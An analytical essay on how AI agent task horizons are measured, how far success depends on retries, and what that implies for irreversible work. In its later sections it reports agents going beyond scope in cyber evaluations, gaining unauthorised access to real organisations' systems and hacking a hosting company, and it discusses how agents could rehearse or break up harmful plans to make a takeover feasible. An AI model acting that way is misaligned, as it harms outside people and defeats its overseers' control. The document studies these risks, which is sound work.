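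Models soon reached the limits of the new suite as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the agent in the worked example is right at the limit. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

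Long tasks mainly affect the 50% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon requires many short tasks, which good agents rarely fail. In its January note, METR estimated that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than its entire suite. With 30 tasks in a range, an agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass all of them about one time in five, so a perfect score couldn't establish a 99% success rate. With 300 tasks, that agent would fail 15 on average, while an agent with a 99% success rate would fail three.

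The tasks also have to be diverse, because 300 versions of the same exercise could miss the one type of task the agent fails at in real use. The share of faulty tasks must be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible because of broken instructions or scoring, no agent could succeed on more than 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

### How much the curve matters

METR's curve has another weakness in the range that matters for high reliability. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. A few such failures are so unlikely under a steep curve that fitting produces a shallower one, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

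Perversely, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results on short tasks improve. In its March note, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

METR then tried other curves, including the Weibull curve and several that follow the data without a fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most results stayed within the published intervals, which are wide mainly because the estimates could have been very different with another selection of tasks. Such changes affect a 99% horizon much more. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon doubled while its 50% horizon stayed the same, the formula would give a 99% horizon of about three minutes instead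 of 20 seconds.

One of the alternatives assumes that an agent fails at least one task in 200, however easy the tasks are, which is in line with some research on human error. The success rate then never exceeds 99.5%, so there is no 99.9% horizon and the last row of the earlier table would be meaningless. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that sometimes misreads a simple instruction.

Errors in the human times also distort the curve. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest task times are probably too high on average, since extreme values in noisy data are usually partly due to error. Correcting for this could lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

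Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. An attempt abandoned after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that, but METR excludes failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes the growth rate.

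In their re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption, that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of all 26 systems and assumed nothing about how difficulty relates to human time except that longer tasks are never easier on average. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

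The two models in the re-analysis predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's type of curve did on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement was for older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curves are nearly the same, so the re-analysis gives little reason to change recent estimates of 50% horizons.

The flat range undermines the 99% figures, because 5 minutes and 14 minutes both fall within it. If a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an agent than a 2-minute one, the agent will succeed at nearly the same rate on both. Raising that rate from 98.9% to 99.1% across the range could then move the agent's 99% horizon from under 2 minutes to over 30, while its users would see one fewer failure in every 500 tasks.

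## What rising task horizons say about work without retries

The growth of task horizons is easier to measure than their level, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, an error as large as the typical spread between human workers raised or lowered horizons by a factor of 2.3, but none of the variations in the re-analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

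In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues report that task horizons double every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, with a range of roughly fivefold to fiftyfold. METR's original paper measured a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein put it at about four months since 2024, with low confidence. The update also uses much longer tasks, which take people up to 200 hours, or five working weeks.

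The agents METR evaluates can test and fix their work within a run, so a tenfold rise in task horizon doesn't necessarily mean they can do ten times as much without retries. The update gives further reason for caution, since it finds that agents do somewhat worse on tasks that cost more than others of the same length, and that they appear to show worse judgement than experts when feedback isn't clear and fast. Costlier tasks may leave less room for failed attempts, though they may also just be more specialised.

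Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An agent can't test whether a researcher will find its evaluation useful, so it has to predict this. But such tasks also require taste and knowledge of the field, so an agent with good foresight about its actions could still do poorly.

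### Two ways to double a horizon

Task horizons could be growing because agents foresee more and make fewer mistakes, or because they notice and repair more of their mistakes and have larger budgets for doing so. In a simple model, either can produce the same trend.

Let an agent have a 5% chance of making a mistake at each step, and let it repair 80% of its mistakes. Each step then has a 1% chance of ruining the run, and the agent's 50% horizon is 69 steps. Halving the 1% doubles the horizon. The agent can get there by making half as many mistakes or by repairing 90% of them instead of 80%. (The model ignores the extra steps that repairs take.)

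| | Old agent | Better foresight | Better repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake per step | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Share of mistakes repaired | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% horizon | 69 steps | 138 steps | 138 steps |
| 50% horizon if no mistake can be repaired | 14 steps | 27 steps | 14 steps |
| Success on a 69-step task | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| Success on that task without any mistake | 3% | 17% | 3% |
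| Repairs per solved 69-step task | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

The two improved agents have the same horizon and the same success rate, so METR's method can't distinguish them. But better foresight doubles the horizon an agent reaches without repairs, raises first-try success almost sixfold and halves the number of repairs. Better repair doesn't change the horizon without repairs or first-try success, and it slightly increases the number of repairs. If the evaluator removes the feedback that shows the agent its mistakes, only the agent with better foresight will do better than the old one.

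Evaluators have to count repairs on the same tasks for both models, because an average over the tasks each model solves would hide the improvement in foresight. At its new horizon of 138 steps, the agent with better foresight makes 2.8 repairs per solved task, the same number the old agent made at its horizon of 69 steps.

A larger budget is consistent with either reading, because the agent can spend it on further attempts, which has the same effect as better repair, or on reasoning before it acts, which may reduce the number of mistakes.

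### From GPT-4 to o1

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes the growth up to early 2025 mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. The first part of this explanation favours the repair reading.

METR's evidence came from people who read through the logs. They also sorted a sample of failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and by o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, according to the main cause:

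| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated failed actions fell from 39% of failures to 6%. One of the older models misplaced a backslash in a Python file and never managed to remove it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place in a file and then duplicated a method, but after several failed edits it rewrote the whole file and succeeded. It was better at repairing its mistakes, which would not have helped an agent whose first edit was final.

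The table can't show that planning stayed the same, because it counts only failures. O1 solved more tasks than GPT-4, so its failures came from harder tasks, where good planning is more difficult. The models also used different scaffolds. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time, and the scaffold executed it. For o1, the scaffold collected six candidate commands, had the model score each one twice and executed the best. Choosing among candidates before acting is planning, and it may have prevented some of the repetition.

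The rise in early submissions deserves more attention than it has had. METR acknowledges in its paper that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, except for submitting an answer too soon. Submission is the one irreversible action that agents often take in these tests. In half of its 32 failures, o1 abandoned the work by submitting either nonsense or a solution it hadn't checked. The sample is small and o1's failures came from harder tasks, so this doesn't prove that o1 was more careless than GPT-4, but it gives no sign that agents were becoming more careful with final actions as their task horizons rose.

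METR observes that agents often write code in one go. This is evidence of foresight only to the extent that the code is right the first time, because an agent that submits wrong code this way has merely skipped checking its work.

Agents in the 2025 paper often acted before gathering the information they needed, even when gathering it carried no penalty. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file documenting an interface. The agents typically guessed the addresses they needed, got an error and only then read the file. In a hacking task, they had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies the encoding. These runs still count as successes if the agent eventually completes the task. The models are nearly two years old, and current ones probably behave better,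 but the trend line starts with the older ones.

### Messy tasks and permanent mistakes

METR's paper contains one analysis that bears directly on irreversibility. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, properties that are common in real work and likely to trouble an agent. Each factor is either present or absent, and a task's score is the number present. Four of the factors concern retries:

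- A task allows irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak practitioner (at the 20th percentile) would have more than a 20% chance of making one in the first half of the work. The mistake has to lower the best score still achievable.
- A task is hard to reset if the agent couldn't easily get back to the starting state without having planned for it.
- A task has limited resources if success depends on using up something wisely, such as a fixed number of queries.
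- A task lacks verification if the agent has no ready way to check its answer during the run.

Each additional point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1%, compared with what the task's length alone would predict. The messiness score explained about a quarter of the remaining variation between tasks.

This effect is substantial, but it is for the total score, so it doesn't estimate how much irreversible mistakes alone reduce success. The sample couldn't provide a good estimate of that anyway, because so few of its tasks penalize single mistakes. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, so nobody knows whether the effect stays linear at higher scores. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the effect did stay linear, success on such a task would be 47% to 96% lower than on an average METR task of the same length.

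The ratings are also subjective. Two contractors and one researcher assigned them, and METR chose factors it expected the models of the time to struggle with. That choice may exaggerate the effect. Rein told AXRP that a colleague would call none of the tasks messy, because a program scores them all and the instructions state what to do.

Making a task messier sometimes even helps an agent. METR took a task about finding a fact in a set of documents and replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original task, the question mentioned the "AR report", but the file was called "ARA report". O1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name to go by, it searched more widely.

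METR also found that, on tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the messier and the cleaner half. If growth had come only from repair, progress would probably have been slower on the messier tasks, where it is often harder to notice a mistake or start again. The similar progress is therefore some evidence for the foresight reading, but it is weak because even the messier half consisted mostly of tasks in which an agent could recover from its errors.

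Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function, with a penalty for every query. An agent can still learn by trial and error in such tasks, but it has to choose each query carefully.

### Tokens and actions

In late 2025, agents took too few actions to have reached longer task horizons by brute force. Rein said that METR's scaffold had a limit of about 8 million tokens per run, which METR told the models about. On the longer tasks, agents took something like 10 to 50 actions, with a lot of reasoning before each. But 50 actions leave plenty of room for ten mistakes and ten repairs, so agents may still have reached longer horizons by repairing their mistakes.

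Cost wasn't much of a constraint at that time either. In METR's 2025 paper, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. The paper notes that this left room to spend more, for example by making several attempts and keeping the best, which had raised scores on some of the tasks in earlier research.

Newer models may make better use of extra computing. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) writes that some models benefit from extra computing only up to the most they used per task in training, while others keep improving beyond that point. Tillman calls this second ability compute extrapolation, and argues that some models now have it and that it makes dangerous capabilities much harder to evaluate. Such a model may have a different task horizon for each computing budget rather than a single one.

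Part of the growth in task horizons may come from larger budgets. An evaluator could measure how much by testing the same model under different budgets, with separate limits on reasoning tokens and actions. If the horizon grows when only the reasoning limit rises, the agent is using the extra tokens to plan further ahead. If it grows mainly when the agent may take more actions, the agent depends on interacting with the environment, and the evaluator can use its log to count how many of those actions were repairs and how many were inspections.

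Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, though there was too little early data to be sure. Checkable answers make it easy to train models by reinforcement learning and, at least for code, to repair mistakes when the models are in use. But when a model works out a mathematical answer before any contact with an environment, the definitions used here count all of that work as planning. So faster progress in checkable fields doesn't by itself show whether planning or retry ability improved.

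### Both readings are partly right

Models have become better at planning, not just at repairing their mistakes. Without any feedback, frontier models now write plans that were far beyond GPT-4, and two commercial coding agents fixed almost as many bugs without running tests as they did when running them.

But most of the successful Terminal-Bench runs included a recovery from an error, so repair matters too. Planning and repair have probably both improved, but nobody has measured in what proportion.

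If half of each doubling in the published horizon comes from fewer mistakes and half from better repair, the horizon without repairs grows only as the square root of the published one. With a published doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon without repairs would double every 7.2 months and grow about threefold a year, while the published horizon would grow about tenfold. If all the growth came from repair, the horizon without repairs wouldn't grow at all.

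### Horizons inside AI companies

Companies have also started to publish evidence from real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own researchers, agents succeeded without human help on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March.

This agrees surprisingly well with METR's growth rate. On METR's curve, with the slope used earlier (an 80% horizon one fifth as long as the 50% horizon), raising the success rate from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length requires a horizon 3.4 times as long. A horizon that grows this much in seven months doubles about every four months.

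An agent can succeed without human help and still rely on retries. If it runs its code, reads the error and fixes it, it still counts as working alone. The figure shows that researchers had to step in less often, which could be because agents got better at planning or because they got better at retrying.

The results also vary widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Checking a training run is largely inspection, so a mistake usually breaks nothing. Complex inference code requires many decisions that have to fit together, which gives an agent more chances to make a mistake it doesn't notice.

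Such differences make the average sensitive to what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents' success rate stays at 79% on one kind of task and 25% on another. If researchers delegate only the harder kind at first, and the easier kind later makes up 39% of what they delegate, the average rises from 25% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. This change would produce nearly the whole increase that OpenAI reported.

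The actual shift may have gone in the other direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If so, the average understates how much they improved. The September report also announces that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal doesn't include a success rate, so a system could meet it and still fail half the tasks that take an afternoon.

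### Naam's criticism

A few days after OpenAI's November report, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the ECI estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models.

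For the best models available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours. Naam gives this as 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal 80% horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tasks with a clear result that a program can check, while real work is messier.

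The essay lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right measure. This is a fair point about the size of the gap, because the benchmark horizon was converted from another score rather than measured by METR. A different conversion could change the 33 to 15 or 60, but it seems unlikely to reduce it to one.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This is hard to test because Naam had little data from Anthropic, and criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and reported in early November that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's progress, but the public version of the report was heavily redacted.

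The third concerns impossible tasks. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or give instructions that no one could follow. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, with the same slope as before, this makes the 80% horizon about a fifth as long.

Impossible tasks could also help to explain why OpenAI's two sets of figures seem to disagree. A fixed share of failures on short tasks would hold down the 80% horizon even as success on longer tasks kept rising. The 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks and the 80% horizon of 12 minutes imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about 11 times the 80% horizon. One would expect such a shallow curve if some requests fail regardless of length. Shifts in what researchers delegate could have the same effect.

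Differences in familiarity with the work could also explain much of the 33-fold gap. METR's human times come from people with little context. If OpenAI's researchers judge a task's length by how long they would need themselves, they would give the same task a much lower figure. For the 2025 paper, METR timed outside contractors on issues from one of its own code repositories, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers, although the comparison covered only a handful of issues.

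One of those issues required writing simple comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half. The models of the time never completed it. Whether that counts as failing a short task or a fairly long one depends on whose time is used.

Naam is right that a company can't necessarily hand over a day's work to an agent with a benchmark horizon of a day. Real work differs from benchmarks in context, clarity of the request and quality of feedback, and any of these could lower success even if the agent could always undo its actions. The gap between benchmarks and real work therefore doesn't measure how much agents depend on retries. Researchers at OpenAI and Google mostly use agents for code and experiments, which an agent can run again. Success would fall further than Naam describes for an agent that has only one chance.

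### The measurement that would decide it

The paired test with and without undo can separate the two readings if the evaluator also removes test feedback and repeats the comparison for each new release. In the restricted version, the agent can still read files and see the results of its actions. Removing undo and test feedback separately as well as together is also useful, since an agent may cope with losing one but not the other.

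Human working times should stay as they were in the normal version, so that both horizons use the same scale. A few people should also try the restricted tasks, to check that a careful expert can do them without tests. This check will exclude many of METR's longest tasks, which are largely debugging.

The evaluator then fits two horizons for each model and calculates their ratio. In the simple model above, the old agent's horizon is 69 steps in the normal version and 14 without repairs, a ratio of about five. If the growth comes from foresight, both horizons rise together and the ratio stays near five. If it comes from repair, the horizon without repairs stays at 14 steps, and the ratio reaches about 50 after a year of tenfold growth.

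A difference that large should be visible even though individual horizon estimates are very uncertain. Using the same tasks in both versions helps, because a set that happens to be easy for agents will probably raise both horizons. METR's 2025 paper similarly argues that the slope of its trend is more certain than any one horizon because errors are strongly correlated between models. An even split between the two causes would be harder to detect, because the ratio would rise only from five to about 16 in a year, and wide intervals could easily hide that for the first few releases.

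The tasks have to stay fixed, which they don't in METR's published series. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite, it also removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others. Those changes are sensible, but for this purpose the evaluator has to rerun the older models whenever a task changes. The older models also need the same scaffold and the same limits on tokens and actions as the new ones, or gains from a larger budget could be mistaken for better foresight.

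Companies could collect some of this evidence from their own logs with little effort. For each task researchers delegate, a company could record whether the agent's first complete solution was correct, how many repairs followed and whether anyone had to undo something. If OpenAI had published these figures next to the rise from 23% to 46%, readers could see whether its agents now get more right the first time. The company would also need to rerun a fixed sample of old requests with each new model, to allow for changes in what people delegate.

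## Using the scores where there is only one chance

Suppose a company wants an agent to move its customer records to a new database and then delete the old copy. If the agent succeeds, the company saves €1,000 of staff time. If the agent copies records wrongly and then deletes the originals, replacing them costs €20,000. Nobody can undo the deletion, so the company has to decide beforehand whether the agent's chance of success is high enough.

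### When acting is worth the risk

The scoring rule for agents that may stop also works with money in place of points. If p is the probability of success, G the gain and L the loss, acting brings pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than nothing only if

p > L / (G + L)

In the example, the loss is 20 times the gain, so the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would do well on most leaderboards, but it would cost this company an average of €1,100 per attempt.

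The threshold rises if there is a good alternative. If an employee could do the job for a net gain of €600, the agent would have to beat €600 instead of zero, which takes a success rate of 98.1%.

Adding a check before the irreversible step can help more than switching to a better agent. Suppose the 90% agent compares the two databases before deleting anything, at a cost of €50, and the comparison catches 80% of bad copies with no false alarms. The agent then succeeds in 90% of cases, stops in 8% and destroys records in 2%. The average result changes from a loss of €1,100 to a gain of €450.

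The formula assumes that gains and losses average out over many decisions. They don't if one failure would bankrupt the company, so the threshold should be higher in that case. L should also include losses to other people, such as the customers whose records disappear.

In the formula, p is the chance that this agent completes this job at the first attempt. A success rate measured with undo usually overstates p, so the rate measured without undo in a paired test is a better starting point. Even that rate is an average over tasks. An agent that averages 96% may fail every time on one unusual kind of database, and a company that uses that kind should not let the agent start the job.

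### How many successes are enough

If an agent has a failure rate of q, the probability that it succeeds in all of n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect record is the q at which this probability is 5%. That bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With six runs, a common number in agent evaluations, a perfect record rules out only failure rates above 39%.

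The table shows how many straight successes it takes to support different thresholds:

| Loss compared with gain | Success rate needed | Straight successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5 |
| 9 times | 90% | 29 |
| 20 times | 95.2% | 62 |
| 99 times | 99% | 299 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 2,995 |

One failure doesn't rule out claiming a 99% success rate, but it raises the number of runs needed from 299 to 473, and a second failure raises it to 628. The evaluator has to choose the number of runs in advance, since anyone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will eventually succeed by luck.

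Good agents often fail such a test. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% makes half as many mistakes as the 99% standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of 299 straight successes. At 99.9%, the chance is 74%.

The runs also have to be as varied as the work. To support a claim about migrations in general, the evaluator needs 299 different migrations, drawn from the kinds of job the agent will get.

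Most jobs involve more than one irreversible action. An agent that succeeds at each action 99% of the time will complete 100 independent actions without a failure only 36.6% of the time, by the same multiplication as in pass^k. To have a 99% chance of completing all 100, it needs a success rate of about 99.99% per action, and supporting that rate would take about 29,800 straight successes.

If failures cluster, the 36.6% is too low. An agent that completely misunderstands 1% of jobs and handles the rest perfectly gets through all 100 actions 99% of the time. An evaluator can avoid assuming anything about how failures are related by testing whole jobs. Completing 299 jobs of 100 actions each without a failure would support the 99% claim, and it takes about as many actions as the 29,800.

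Published figures sometimes contain such an assumption without stating it. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) cites a benchmark of tax work on which the best models were right 78% of the time on one attempt, and right on all of five attempts 29% of the time. Since 0.78⁵ is 28.9%, either every task was about equally hard for the models or someone calculated the second figure from the first.

Developers mostly deal with the problem by keeping runs short. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the deployed agents with usable data took at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes all ten about 90% of the time.

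### Whether agents know their own chances

Few companies can afford thousands of test runs for every kind of job. An agent that could estimate its chance of success on each job would need less testing, because it could decline any job where its estimate fell below the threshold.

Such estimates can be poorly calibrated, meaning too high or too low overall. They can also discriminate poorly, meaning they fail to separate the jobs the agent will complete from the ones it won't. The usual score for discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every success above every failure scores 1.

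Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on how well models predict their own success. They first asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

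In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. Barkan and colleagues picked the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting everything therefore earned nothing on average, while perfect judgement would have earned 50 cents per offer. The model could see how its earlier jobs had turned out.

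Over 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell to about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The model had become more cautious, but no better at predicting which tasks it could solve. All the models made approximately rational decisions given their own estimates, so the main fault was in the estimates.

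The stakes in this experiment were mild. If each failure had cost $20, accepting everything would have lost an average of $9.50 per offer.

In the third experiment, models worked on 499 issues from SWE-bench Verified and made a new estimate of their chances of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only one of the ten models, GPT-4o, became much less overconfident. Models with reasoning did no better than those without.

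*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model wrote the patch, and another estimated the chance of success, either before work began or after seeing the finished patch. The second copy could read files but not run code.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after seeing the patch | Discrimination before work began | Discrimination after seeing the patch |
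|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the patch seems to have made discrimination slightly worse, perhaps because a plausible patch is reassuring, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Estimates made during the run weren't much use either. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs and GPT's in 71%, and confidence fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

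Asking the second copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. The share of failed patches given an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT, though, the request lowered the estimates for good and bad patches equally. A simple statistical correction did better, cutting the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01.

Corrections of this kind do not improve discrimination, and poor discrimination is the greater obstacle for irreversible actions. If an agent has an average success rate of 35% and a discrimination score of 0.62, and its estimates for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, even its most confident 1% of attempts would succeed only about 60% of the time. With a threshold of 95.2%, that agent should decline every task in the set.

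Consulting several models is not an easy way to predict whether an attempt will succeed. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these unanimous predictions were right.

All of these models are about a year old or older, and training may improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent attempts each task several times, and the results also teach it to predict success at every step. The paper reports that this turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal in all the environments tested. However, the agent learns its odds from many failed runs, so an evaluator should check whether the estimates stay accurate on jobs it has not practiced.

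### Damage outside the task

An accurate estimate of success doesn't cover harm that the success check ignores. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the agents went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and this affected real people and organisations.

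AISI could reset the simulated network after each run but couldn't undo what had happened to people outside it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the agents' behaviour as sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its testing around the end of September.

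Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. A score based only on whether the agent found the data would leave all of this out.

Agents can also be wrong about whether an action is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to treat any action as permanent.

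Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. A test of 299 runs would almost certainly have missed events this rare.

### Harms that allow many tries

Risk assessors use the same scores to judge what an agent could do if it or its user intended harm. The right score depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. If the agent writes a scam message for thousands of people, one success is enough and failures matter little, so assessors should use pass@k at a large k. They should use the first-attempt success rate for a plan that collapses at the first mistake.

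The choice can reverse the conclusion. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, while an agent with a 90% chance of success per step has a 0.5% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. The first agent is much less capable on any single try, but over 50 attempts it is almost certain to cause the harm.

An assessor also has to ask how many attempts are realistic, which depends on how many copies of the agent are running and how long each one works. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If 300 agents each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

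### Is weak one-shot competence reassuring?

Skorburg argues that unreliability is a safeguard against AI takeover for now, because a takeover would require agents that could carry it out reliably, often over long periods and against opposition, and current agents can't. The essay relies partly on a study by Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The *Claw-Eval* results are consistent with this, since newer models improved less on pass^3 than on pass@3. They did improve on both, though, and Skorburg expects the gap to close eventually.

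The argument is sound for a harm that requires an unbroken run of successes by an agent that has never practised. The two main replies concern how often harms fit that description.

An agent may rehearse on a copy of the task. The blind agent in the corridor of six doors almost never gets through at the first attempt, but if it could practise in an identical corridor and remember the results, it would soon open every real door the first time. Its score without practice would not predict this.

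However, rehearsal helps only to the extent that the copy behaves like the real thing. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of working in reality as it did in practice, the whole sequence works 36% of the time. Software is often easy to copy exactly, but the reply is much weaker for an organisation full of people who react to what the agent does, because that is not easy to copy.

The other reply is that an agent may divide the work into reversible steps. If it can repair mistakes in 45 of the 50 steps, only five have to be right the first time. With a 90% chance of getting each step right, its chance of success is 59%, compared with 0.5% if all 50 had to be right the first time. A test would therefore greatly understate the risk if it allowed no mistakes, and overstate it if it allowed retries on every step.

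Assessors can test both replies. They can give the agent practice runs before the scored attempt, let it fix any mistakes it could fix in real use, and report the result next to the score without practice. If practice barely helps and many steps are irreversible, weak one-shot competence is evidence of low risk.

An agent that can predict which jobs it would fail, and declines them, is safer for the company with the customer records. But Barkan and colleagues point out that the same self-knowledge makes an agent more useful for a cyberattack, where a failed action can lead to detection. They think poor self-knowledge limits several current risks and warn that agents' self-knowledge could improve quickly.

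### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most prominent recent judgement of this type is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which concludes that, as of July 2026, the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The report treats reversible and irreversible threats in separate claims, which makes sense because monitoring after the fact can limit only reversible harm.

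METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

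METR has used this kind of reasoning before. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it also cited the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 as a reason to think the risk of sabotage was low.

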